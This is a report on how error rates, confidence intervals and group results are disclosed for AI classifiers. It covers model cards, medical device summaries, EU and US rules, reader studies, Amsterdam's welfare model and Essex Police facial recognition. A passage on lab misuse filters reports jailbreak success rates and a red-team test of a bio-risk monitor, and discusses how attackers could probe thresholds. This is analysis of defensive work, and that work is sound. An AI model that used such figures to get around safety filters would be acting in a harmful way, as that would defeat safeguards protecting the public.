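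Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, closely read ten model cards, five that earlier studies had praised and five for models that were popular on Hugging Face in early 2025. All ten described the data, the process or the results of training and evaluation. None explained which factors affect the model's accuracy, although the 2019 model card proposal included a separate section for factors.

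Model cards have become more common, but many are very short. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers 1.86 million models, 67% of which had a card. The median card was about 238 words long. Cards for adapted models tended to be shorter than those for the original models and more often used templates or automatically generated text. This is a problem because adapting a model can change its error rates, so the original card's figures may no longer apply.

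In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models as of January 2026 and found model cards for 498. The documentation for 183 models contained at least one keyword about harmful bias or about outputs becoming too uniform. A keyword does not show that anyone tested for these problems, and Chae and colleagues complain that safety sections often consist of warnings such as "may generate harmful content", with no description of any test. Within the 500, a model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how much its documentation covered, so a deployer cannot assume that a widely used model is well documented.

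*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 individual published test results for 5,816 models, mostly from tests of language models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the published record lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template. Where a developer and an outside tester had both reported a result, the outside testers reported 16.6% of these settings and the developers reported none.

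For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers usually had nothing to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. Differences in settings probably explain some of this variation, and an ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for them.

These studies show how often developers discuss evaluation, but not how often they state its precision. The best figure for that is still from Christodoulou and colleagues' review of medical imaging, in which one of 221 papers gave confidence intervals. Confidence intervals are unlikely to be much more common in model cards, which often get less scrutiny than conference papers.

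### Summaries of medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a summary of the evidence for most AI-enabled devices that it allows onto the market. For *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (2021), Eric Wu, Kevin Wu and colleagues read the summaries of 130 devices from 2015 to 2020. Only 17 mentioned performance in demographic subgroups. The summaries for 59 devices did not give the number of patients or images in the test, so a hospital could not use them to calculate a confidence interval. Among the other 71 devices, the median test size was 300 patients or images. If 150 of 300 patients have the disease and the device detects 90% of those 150, the 95% confidence interval for its true positive rate is 84% to 94%.

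*A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) extended the count to 692 devices. Only 3.6% of the summaries gave the race or ethnicity of study participants, and 81.6% did not give their ages.

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) covered 903 devices, of which only 505 had a clinical performance study in their summaries. Of those studies, 28.7% had sex-specific data and 23.2% had age-related subgroups. As a share of all 903 devices, the figures are 16% and 13%. In the 2021 review, 13% of devices had any subgroup analysis. The reviews used different definitions, so this comparison is rough, but it shows no sign of rapid progress.

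Companies send the FDA much more than the agency publishes, so a company may have run a test that is missing from the public summary, and a reviewer may have seen subgroup results that a hospital cannot see. The counts are therefore a better guide to what buyers can find out than to how carefully companies test.

### Filters that screen for misuse

AI laboratories also run classifiers on their own products, for instance to block requests for help with making biological weapons. These filters have thresholds and error rates too. Failing to block a harmful request could help an attacker, while a false positive blocks a legitimate question, perhaps from a biologist.

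Anthropic has published figures for both kinds of error. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the share of 10,000 artificial attack prompts that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4% with the company's filters running. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which Anthropic described as not statistically significant. The increase could still be real. If it is 0.38 points, a service with a million conversations a day would refuse about 3,800 more of them, and most would be harmless if attacks are rare. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic for a later version.

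OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports a test of a monitor for biological risks. Testers spent about a thousand hours producing 309 unsafe conversations, and in a simulation the monitor caught all but four of them (98.7%). If the conversations were independent, the 95% interval is about 96.7% to 99.5%. OpenAI gave neither an interval nor a false positive rate with this result, but warned that the simulation left out attackers who try something new after the monitor blocks them.

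An outsider cannot work out from these figures the score at which a filter blocks a request, or whether it blocks some groups of legitimate users more than others. The refusal rates are still useful because they come from real traffic, with its actual mix of harmful and harmless requests.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, welfare, policing and medicine. Article 15 requires the developer to declare "the levels of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics" in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, those instructions must also describe any known circumstances that may affect accuracy and, "when appropriate", the system's performance for the groups of people on whom deployers will use it.

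Annex IV lists what the developer must put in a separate technical file for the authorities. The list includes "the degrees of accuracy for specific persons or groups of persons" and does not qualify this requirement with "when appropriate". The file must also contain the metrics for "potentially discriminatory impacts" and an explanation of why the chosen performance metrics suit the system.

These provisions do not mention confidence intervals or decision thresholds. Article 9 requires developers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", but these appear to be pass marks for the test, not the score at which a system flags someone. On a literal reading, a developer could declare an accuracy of 94.95% for the classifier in the 10,000-case example without reporting its precision or threshold. Annex IV would be harder to satisfy, because the developer would have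 to explain why accuracy is a suitable metric when a classifier that flagged nobody would be 99% accurate.

The public will not see all of this. The instructions go to the deployer, and the developer keeps the technical file but must show it to the authorities on request. Developers of many high-risk systems must also upload their instructions to a public EU database, but the Act exempts systems for law enforcement, migration and border control. A police force that buys a face-search system would therefore receive accuracy figures that the people it searches for might never see.

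None of these duties applies yet. In May 2026 the EU adopted an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that postponed them. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, according to European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

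The delay was partly due to late technical standards. A system that conforms to an official "harmonised" standard counts as complying with the corresponding part of the Act, so these standards will largely determine what "relevant accuracy metrics" means in practice. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were working on the others, which could still include a requirement to report intervals and thresholds.

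### US rules for medical software

In its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025), the FDA recommends that companies give performance estimates with confidence intervals and break the results down by characteristics such as sex, age, race and ethnicity. An appendix contains a sample model card that companies can adapt for users. FDA guidance is not legally binding, though a company that ignores it risks a slower review.

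Many of the prediction tools in hospital record systems fall outside the FDA's device review. The main federal disclosure rule for these tools has been part of a certification programme run by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). The programme is voluntary, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes.

Since January 2025, a rule has required certified software with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, to show users 31 "source attributes" (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). These include the tool's funding, intended population, training data, known risks, validation and performance. The performance attributes cover "validity" and "fairness", measured both on data from the same source as the training data and on outside data. The rule does not mention intervals or specify which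 measures to use. If a developer has no results from outside data, the software only has to indicate that the information is unavailable.

ONC has abolished this requirement, but the change has not yet taken effect. The office proposed to "fully remove" what it called the AI model card requirements in ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, and announced its final decision on 26 October 2026. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for a few provisions that follow on 1 January, according to GAO's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a review by the congressional audit office. Developers will also no longer have to apply the programme's risk-management practices to their predictive tools. Those duties included monitoring whether a model's performance drifts, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health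 IT Compliance*.

ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. A large majority of commenters opposed the proposal. Some replied that the cards mattered most to the hospital staff who buy software and check its safety, rather than to clinicians on a ward. This reply is persuasive because a purchasing committee might read a card once before a decision that affects thousands of patients, and a count of how often clinicians open the card would hardly reflect that.

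The remaining protection against discrimination requires hospitals and other healthcare providers to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use characteristics such as race and to reduce the risk of discrimination. It does not require software companies to give them the error rates they would need to do this.

Hospitals can still use their contracts to require the information from vendors, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large hospital system could ask for more than the 31 attributes, including confusion matrices at several thresholds. A small hospital has less bargaining power, so it would have benefited more from a rule that applied to every vendor.

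Some figures become public only through lawsuits. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for records of a Medicare pilot that uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, rising to 84% after human review. Reviewers therefore reversed 22 of every 38 decisions not to approve, or 58%. Human reviewers can be wrong too, but patients and doctors would want this kind of figure before the pilot began.

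Outside medicine, New York City's law on hiring audits is a rare American rule that makes employers publish results by group.

### Reporting standards

Research standards are much more specific than laws. TRIPOD+AI, by Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), is a 27-item checklist for studies of clinical prediction models. It calls for performance estimates "with confidence intervals, including for any key subgroups". If the model sorts patients into categories, researchers should also explain how they chose the thresholds.

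STARD-AI, by Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025), is a 40-item checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy. It builds on a 2015 version that already covered the precision of the results and the reasons for each cut-off. Researchers using the 2015 version also had to distinguish cut-offs they had set in advance from those they explored afterwards, which makes it easier to spot a cut-off chosen to make the results look better. The AI version adds items on data, algorithmic bias and fairness.

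| Rule or standard | Precision | Decision threshold | Results by group | Force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Not named | Not named | "When appropriate" | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| US health-IT rule | Not named | Not named | Measures of "fairness" | Ends on 28 December 2026 |
| TRIPOD+AI | Confidence intervals | How researchers chose it | Key subgroups | Voluntary, though some journals require it |
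| STARD-AI | Confidence intervals | Reasons, and whether set in advance | Bias and fairness | Voluntary, though some journals require it |

Publishing a checklist does not ensure that researchers follow it. Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2022), in *Completeness of reporting of clinical prediction models developed using supervised machine learning*, checked 152 articles from 2018 and 2019 against the original 2015 version of TRIPOD. The median article followed 38.7% of the items.

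*Evaluation Cards* tries to avoid this problem by automating much of the work, so developers don't have to fill in every field. Reuel and colleagues reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviewed 12 people who produce or use test results, then built a system that combines published results and benchmark descriptions in one record. For each result, the system shows whether the settings needed to repeat it are missing, how complete the documentation is, who reported it, and whether it is comparable with other scores. Readers can also trace a headline score to the part of the benchmark and the metric behind it.

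This makes missing information visible with very little effort from developers. It cannot recover what nobody published, however, so the record will be incomplete if a developer never tested older women separately. The system is also designed around benchmarks for general-purpose models. Its breakdown by parts of a benchmark, such as algebra within a mathematics test, does not show how accuracy differs between groups of people. A completed TRIPOD+AI checklist would be more useful to a hospital choosing a sepsis model.

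### Why developers leave figures out

Cost is the most common explanation. The *AI Transparency Atlas* argues that thorough documentation needs dedicated staff, that companies in a hurry put the product first, and that the relevant information is spread among engineers, safety teams and communications staff who rarely work together. ONC made a similar argument about the burden on software companies. It estimated savings of $1.55 billion, but that figure covers the whole rule, which removes 14 certification requirements and revises seven others, so the estimate does not show what the model cards cost.

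Writing a model card takes little time. For an experiment on downloads, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 models in an average of 40 minutes each. Adding a confidence interval or a confusion matrix for a test that the developer has already run takes a few lines of code, so effort is a poor excuse for leaving these out. Group results can take much more work, since they need many positive cases from every group. A small developer that cannot collect enough cases can still publish the counts it has and mark the other groups as untested.

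Many developers also lack group labels, and some worry that privacy law forbids them to collect any. The AI Act's 2024 text removes part of this legal obstacle in Europe by allowing developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. It doesn't require people to disclose their ethnicity. Developers without this data can still report results by age, site or equipment if they have those records.

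Companies also fear that openness will help their competitors. The *Atlas* mentions that detailed documentation might reveal training methods, data sources and model design. Error rates reveal very little about any of these. They may show that a rival's product is better, which is a reason for buyers to want them.

Legal exposure is a more serious concern. A table that shows a higher miss rate for Black patients could become evidence in a discrimination case, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise against testing at all. Silence also has risks, because outsiders may run the test themselves, as the University of Michigan did with Epic's sepsis model, and a company may find it harder to defend a gap it never looked for than one it found and tried to fix. Still, a developer that publishes its results when its rivals don't takes on a risk that they avoid. Voluntary disclosure does little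 to change that, which is the main argument for a rule that binds all developers.

The last objection, that people will game a threshold once they know it, applies only where they can see their scores. A spammer who knows that a filter blocks emails at 0.95 can then rewrite a message until it scores 0.94. Anyone can paste an essay into a commercial text detector and read the result, so hiding the threshold there achieves little. A suspect in a police face search never sees a similarity score and usually cannot change the photograph, so knowing the threshold would probably not help. Secrecy is easiest to justify for a laboratory's misuse filter, where attackers can make thousands of attempts and may learn from each one.

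A developer can keep the threshold secret and still publish the error rates it produces. If the developer published a false positive rate of, say, 0.4%, with an uncertainty interval and a breakdown by language or profession, legitimate users would know how often to expect a wrongful refusal, and attackers would learn almost nothing useful. Miss rates for particular kinds of attack are more sensitive because attackers could use them to find where the filter is weak. The developer could give those rates to an outside auditor and publish only the overall miss rate.

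## Whether readers notice, understand and use the figures

The main argument for publishing error rates is that they lead to better decisions about deployment. This requires four conditions. The figures must reach the person who decides, that person must understand them, the figures must differ from what the person expected or between the available options, and the person must have both the authority and a reason to act on the difference. The figures don't improve the decision if a hospital's buyer never opens the document containing them, or if the buyer reads that a product misses 40% of cases but has no alternative to buy. If each condition held 70% of the time, independently of the others, published figures would change only about a quarter of the decisions they could have improved.

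Reporting can also help when nobody reads the card, because a developer may find a fault while preparing the results and fix it. Its effect on developers therefore needs separate evidence from its effect on readers.

### The download experiment

Liang and colleagues tested whether better model cards attract users. In November 2022, a team member who worked at Hugging Face wrote cards of about 600 words for 42 fairly popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. The team compared each model's average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the new card was added, and did the same for 92 similar models whose cards it left alone. It divided each model's downloads by that model's earlier average so that a few very popular models would not dominate. It then estimated the effect by difference-in-differences, subtracting the change in the second group from the change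 in the first.

The employee uploaded the cards in two batches, a week apart, and downloads rose much more after the second. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, with a 95% interval from −1.5% to 5.9%, while downloads of the comparison models rose by 2.4%. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29.0%, with an interval from 10.6% to 47.5%, while downloads of the comparison models did not change significantly.

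Liang and colleagues' suggestion that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch is not very convincing, because the holiday also fell within three weeks of the second batch, and downloads of the comparison models were measured over the same holiday. The estimated rise in downloads is about 12% when averaged over all 42 models, but about 3% when the more precise batch is given more weight. The experiment is therefore some evidence that a detailed card can attract downloads, but it doesn't reliably show how many.

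Even a reliable 29% increase in downloads would be weak evidence about deployment. Some downloads come from automated scripts, some people try a model once and delete it, and a single download can end up in a product with a million users. The direction of the effect is also hard to interpret. If readers used error rates well, a card reporting that a classifier misses half of older patients should make hospitals less likely to download it. A card that raised downloads regardless of the performance it reported would promote the model without helping anyone choose. A more informative experiment would be to add cards to both strong and weak models and check whether users moved from the weak ones to the strong ones.

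### What popular models have in common

On Hugging Face, a model's popularity correlates much more strongly with good documentation than with good performance. Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025), in *Model Hubs and Beyond*, studied the 500 most downloaded models that label text as positive, negative or neutral. Four people checked 39 items on every model card, and the team tested the models on tweets, product reviews and financial news. Models with more complete cards tended to have more downloads (a rank correlation of 0.62, where 1 would mean identical rankings). The correlation between downloads and test performance was never above 0.27, and it was slightly negative on the easier texts after the team retrained all the models on the same data.

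This suggests that most users do not choose models by accuracy, though they may have good reasons. A model that does poorly on tweets could be the best one for financial news, and users also care about speed and ease of installation.

Users may also be right to distrust the stated figures. When Kadasi and colleagues tested models that had a usable score on their cards, about 88% scored lower than the card stated. They conclude that developers overstate performance, but this goes too far because the cards rarely identified the test data and the team had to use substitutes. Some of the drop probably comes from the change of dataset. On 1,000 newly labelled Reddit comments, the average F1 score was 0.41, compared with 0.74 on the cards. Chae and colleagues cite other research that found a gap between developers' claims and results in independent deployments.

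A larger study found a similar pattern. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, compared the most popular 10% of 66,909 models with the least popular 80%. The median card had 451 words in the group with many downloads and 234 in the group with few. If someone picked one model from each group at random, the popular one would have the longer card about 65% of the time. Popular models also had more code examples and more links to papers. But the two groups hardly differed in whether their metadata, the machine-readable part of a card, reported any performance results. (Results in the main text of a card did not count towards this measure.)

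Neither study can show that documentation makes a model popular. A well-known company can attract users by its name and also pay someone to write long model cards, and developers have more reason to document a model once it becomes popular.

### Whether readers understand a card

Some readers cannot tell from a model card what the model does, and a reader who doesn't know what counts as a positive cannot make sense of a false positive rate. Crisan and colleagues interviewed 20 analysts who used machine learning models at work but had no university training in machine learning, statistics or computer science. Each analyst explored a standard card for a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. Almost half could not correctly explain what the model did. Four thought it was a general text classifier, and one mistook the training dataset for the model. Three others gave the right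 answer but were not confident in it. The card was harder to understand than most because it combined the documentation for a general language model with the documentation for the version adapted to this task.

Readers can also misunderstand technical terms. One analyst took "bias" to mean overfitting (a model learning the noise in its training data) rather than discrimination. Another said they would "lose patience after 30-40 seconds" if the information was hard to find. Some readers were more critical, including an analyst who distrusted any card with a single metric because the developer might have picked the most flattering one.

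The analysts then tried an interactive card the team designed with advice from ten experts. It let them type in their own sentences, see results for subgroups and read short explanations, and it warned them when a subgroup was very small. Eighteen of the 20 found it easier to read and understand, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work, though four complained of too much information. These opinions are probably too favorable, because everyone saw the standard card first and then got a demonstration of the interactive one from the team that built it. The analysts also did not have to choose a model, so the study cannot show that the interactive card would have helped them choose better.

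Many of the improvements don't need interactivity. A developer can begin a static card with one sentence on what the model predicts and explain each rate in words, such as "of every 100 patients with sepsis, the model misses 40".

### Weighing one group's errors against another's

Understanding a false positive rate is easier than deciding how much it matters. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Value Cards*, using data from 56 students in a university course on AI. The students received eight small model cards. Each card described a model that predicts reoffending and gave its accuracy, false positive rate and false negative rate, overall and for Black and white defendants. Each student picked a model alone, and then 14 teams discussed which one to recommend to policymakers. Some teams also received cards describing the interests of judges, defendants, local residents and fairness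 advocates, or a checklist of social impacts.

Students' average score on a quiz about error rates rose from 0.68 before the exercise to 0.84 a week after it. The average number of metrics they considered important rose from 2.3 to 2.8, and 10 of the 14 teams agreed on a model. However, every team had the model cards, so the study cannot separate the cards' effect from that of the discussion or another week of teaching.

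One observation suggests the discussion mattered a great deal. At the start, many students favoured the model with the highest overall accuracy, even though they had already seen the error rates for both groups. They gave these error rates more weight after hearing classmates argue on behalf of defendants or public safety. Shen and colleagues cite earlier research on people without formal training who build models, which found that many "perceived percentage accuracy as a sole measure of performance" and that flawed models went into use as a result. Group error rates on a card may do little for readers like these unless someone is responsible for asking about them.

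A card that summarizes the gap between groups should also give each group's error rates. One card lists a disparity of 7% in false positive rates and 9% in false negative rates, but the group rates printed beside these figures differ by 9.4 and 20.6 percentage points. Readers can spot the mismatch only because the card includes the group rates.

### How a stated accuracy changes trust

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach asked crowdworkers to predict whether people at real speed-dating events would want to see their date again. For each case, participants made a prediction, saw the model's prediction and could then change their own. After 20 of the 40 cases, they learned how often they and the model had been right.

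In the main experiment, all 1,994 participants saw the same predictions, but the researchers told each participant either that the model had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on earlier data, or nothing about its accuracy. Those told 90% or 95% switched to the model's answer more often than those given a lower figure or none. The stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched before participants received feedback, and 1.4% afterwards. The chance to earn up to $4 for correct answers made no detectable difference.

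Two further experiments varied the model's accuracy on the first 20 cases. The intervals in the table show how precisely one could estimate the model's true accuracy from those 20 cases.

| Participants | Stated accuracy | Correct in first 20 cases | 95% interval | Did the stated accuracy still affect switching? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,994 | None, 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% | 16 | 58% to 92% | Yes, but much less |
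| 757 (these two rows together) | 60% or 90% | 11 | 34% to 74% | No detectable effect |
| | 60% or 90% | 20 | 84% to 100% | Yes |
| 1,042 | 50% or 90% | 11, 16 or 20 | As above | Yes, in all three cases |

It was reasonable for people to stop believing a claim of 90% accuracy after seeing 11 correct answers out of 20, because the interval for those cases excludes 90%. But 16 out of 20 is compatible with 60%, 70% or 90%, so it should not have changed anyone's mind much. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) used the same dating task and also concluded that people rely too heavily on a few observed cases. A deployer's own cases deserve extra weight because they come from the population that matters, but a 20-case pilot is a weak reason to overrule a large test.

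Stating an accuracy might also make a model seem more trustworthy whatever the number is. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people trying to spot deceptive text trusted the model more when told it was 50% accurate than when told nothing about its accuracy, although 50% is no better than chance if half the texts are deceptive. Yin and colleagues found no such effect for stated accuracies of 60% and 70%. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), which also studied deception, guidelines and a statement of accuracy did not significantly increase trust, though this does not rule out a small effect.

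The 2018 study also found that explaining the 50% as a frequency, such as five correct answers in every ten, lowered people's trust in the model to about what it was when they heard no figure. A card can explain an accuracy of 95% in the same way by adding "wrong about one person in 20".

Yin and colleagues describe an experiment by Kennedy and colleagues in which people chose between pairs of imaginary models for predicting reoffending. Participants paid most attention to the amount of training data, who had made the algorithm and its stated accuracy, and less to whether the training data was relevant. Yin and colleagues also cite a study by Kay and colleagues in which people judging whether a classifier was good enough gave more weight to its true positive rate than to its positive predictive value, although the balance depended on the application. Readers who weigh the figures this way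 could easily overlook how many of a classifier's flags are wrong.

### Stating uncertainty and group differences

Rechkemmer and Yin tested one way of reporting uncertainty, which was to show a confidence score with every prediction. People thought a prediction more likely to be right when the model's confidence was higher, but the scores had no reliable effect on how often people followed the model or how much they said they trusted it. The model's stated and observed accuracy affected both. However, an earlier experiment that they cite found that people trusted a model more when its confidence was high, and another found that the ability to use such scores depends on a person's mathematical and logical skills.

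These results do not show whether a confidence interval for the error rate would reduce trust, because the dating experiments gave the stated accuracy as a single percentage and never varied its precision. Lower trust would sometimes be appropriate, as for a model that scored 95% on only 40 cases. Researchers could show people that model's card beside one for a model that scored 95% on 1,000 cases, with and without intervals, and measure how often they prefer the model with the larger test. If intervals made people equally wary of both models, they would have failed to convey the difference in precision.

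Evidence about group differences is also indirect. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 non-experts to make parole decisions. The profiles came from the COMPAS data, but the researchers altered them so that criminal history and reoffending did not depend on race or sex. Each participant made some decisions alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with both a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. Participants showed less ethnic and sex bias with the recommendation and chart than when they decided alone, but adding the chart to the recommendation improved fairness only marginally.

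The recommendations were deliberately balanced between groups, so following them would have made people's decisions fairer. The bias figures came from a random number generator and probably did not help participants work out which recommendations were wrong. The chart may have worked mostly by reminding people to think about bias. This could be useful in a courtroom, but it does not show that readers can use a real table of group error rates well.

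### What writing a card does to its author

Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, built DocML, a tool that shows the sections of a model card next to the code while a developer works. It explains what belongs in each section, links to good examples and flags empty sections before the card is exported. The team gave 16 people who had built models an incomplete card and two tasks of about 20 minutes each. They chose between two models and documented their choice, then built a new model and updated the card. Half of them used DocML.

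Three of the eight people with the DocML tool added ethical content, such as the model's use of race as an input, while none of the eight without it did. This is at best weak evidence that the tool made a difference, because if three of the 16 had been going to add such content anyway, all three would have ended up in the DocML group about 10% of the time. People without the tool wrote more about performance. The tool did not help people find the three inconsistencies that the researchers had planted between the card and the code. The DocML group fixed 9 of a possible 24, and the other group fixed 10.

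Bhat and colleagues had told all participants about model cards beforehand, and they acknowledge that a lab study cannot show what such reminders do in everyday work. The results support the claim that a prompt can make some authors think about a topic they would otherwise have skipped, but they do not show that those authors tested their models more thoroughly or changed them. Authors can also think about a problem and leave it out of the card. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) describes an interview study in which developers were selective about which ethical issues they documented.

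Generating model cards automatically could weaken the benefit authors get from writing them. If a language model fills in the card from the code and the paper, the developer saves time but may never ask why there are no results for older women. Software would be more useful if it ran the missing test instead of describing the tests already done.

### From volunteers to buyers

The size of the trust effects in these experiments is a poor guide to how much a published figure would influence a purchase. A hospital buying a sepsis model, unlike a crowdworker earning $1.50 for 40 guesses about dates, may spend months on the decision and pay for expert advice. It must also consider price, compatibility with its records and the cost of switching, any of which could outweigh a better miss rate.

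The misunderstandings are more likely to carry over, because the analysts in Crisan and colleagues' study used models in their jobs, and a school or small charity choosing a text detector may have nobody with better training. The students in the Value Cards study had an easier task than most buyers. Their eight models all came with the same metrics from the same data, and the false positive rates ranged from 1% to 87%. Real products rarely come with such comparable figures, and they usually differ less. But a purchasing committee whose members represent patients, nurses and managers might benefit from discussion as the students did.

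Doctors and nurses differ from other readers because they can compare a prediction with their own examination of the patient and are responsible for what happens next. Yin and colleagues warned that their finding about money might not hold for doctors making life-or-death decisions. The US health-IT office claimed that clinicians rarely opened model cards during treatment. If this is correct, the figures did not reach clinicians, and we still don't know how they would have used them. A hospital could put the most relevant figure in the alert itself. For example, the University of Michigan could have noted in alerts from the first version of Epic's sepsis model that about one in eight such alerts there was correct.

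A field trial would give better evidence about buyers. A national health service or purchasing consortium could give a randomly chosen half of its purchasing teams a card with intervals, several thresholds and group results, and the other half the vendor's usual brochure. It would record which products each team rejected, which threshold it chose and what it wrote into the contract. If 10% of teams would normally reject a weak product and the card raised that to 25%, the trial would need about 100 teams in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

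## Deployment decisions that followed reported error rates

Evidence on whether people have the authority and a reason to act on an error rate has to come from real decisions, because experiments with volunteers cannot show this. Some organisations stopped using a classifier or changed it after seeing its error rates, while others kept using theirs unchanged. Something other than the error rates could plausibly explain almost every one of these decisions.

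### Amsterdam's welfare model

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a classifier that would replace caseworkers in choosing which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit applicants' homes, and more than half of their investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted fewer and better-targeted investigations without bias against vulnerable groups. It left gender, nationality and age out of the model's 15 inputs and later gave journalists several versions of the model, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

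The first version did badly on the city's own bias test. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
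| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city judged fairness by the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 1.3 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. By the false positive rate, they were 1.7 times as likely, while the false discovery rate was higher for Dutch applicants. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones were worth investigating, so no adjustment could have equalised all the measures at once.

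The city then reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had been worth investigating, it gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to people with a Western one, and it did the opposite for the remaining cases. The share of applicants wrongly flagged became almost equal for the two groups. But the gap in false discovery rates grew, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants.

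In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model. It flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look. The bias also changed direction, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. That November Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the project. According to the Pulitzer Center article, he later said it would have been "very difficult to justify" a pilot whose results showed "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised him.

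"Enormous" seems too strong a word for the difference in error rates between women and men. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 1 point lower for women to 5 points higher. With rates of 20% and 24.4%, the interval would only just exclude zero. The project's manager wanted about 12 more months of testing, which would have helped to establish how large the difference was.

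Smart Check's failure to reduce investigations would have justified stopping it even if it had shown no bias, though a higher threshold might have fixed that failure. The model flagged people with scores above 0.56. More than half of its training cases had been worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. If the true prevalence was 7% and half the training cases were positive, a score of 0.56 corresponds to a risk of about 9% after adjusting for the difference in prevalence. Lighthouse Reports also concluded that the threshold was too low, but noted that raising it would not have fixed the new bias as easily.

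Politics may also explain why Amsterdam ended Smart Check. In 2021 the Dutch government resigned over a scandal in which the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. In March 2022 Amsterdam's own advisory council of welfare recipients and their advocates called for an end to Smart Check. An official who continued the project after a bad bias test would have had no defence if something went wrong.

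The city went back to screening by caseworkers, although its tests had found that they too were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Nobody could tell whether the model or the caseworkers were more biased during the pilot, because the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, called the outcome "a bit like no decision". The figures were a reason for Groot Wassink to reject Smart Check, but they did not show that applicants would be better off without it.

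Residents can see on the city's *Researchworthiness* page in the national Algorithm Register that the model is out of use, but not why it ended. The page still lists the advantages the city expected, including more equal treatment and better judgement than staff, and omits the pilot's results.

### Essex Police's pause

Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and alerts officers when a similarity score reaches a threshold. Essex Police began using Corsight's software in August 2024, with the threshold set at 55 out of 100. Ashby, Housego and Jennings (2026), in *Equality impact assessment*, give the figures Corsight supplied when the force was choosing a product. The false match rate ranged from 0.05% for white women to 0.11% for Black women, which the assessment presents as a "bias differential" of 0.0006. These figures make a false match more than twice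 as likely for Black women as for white women. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that NIST, cited as the source of the accuracy figures, held no information to support them. The campaign group Big Brother Watch accused the force of taking the company's claims "at face value".

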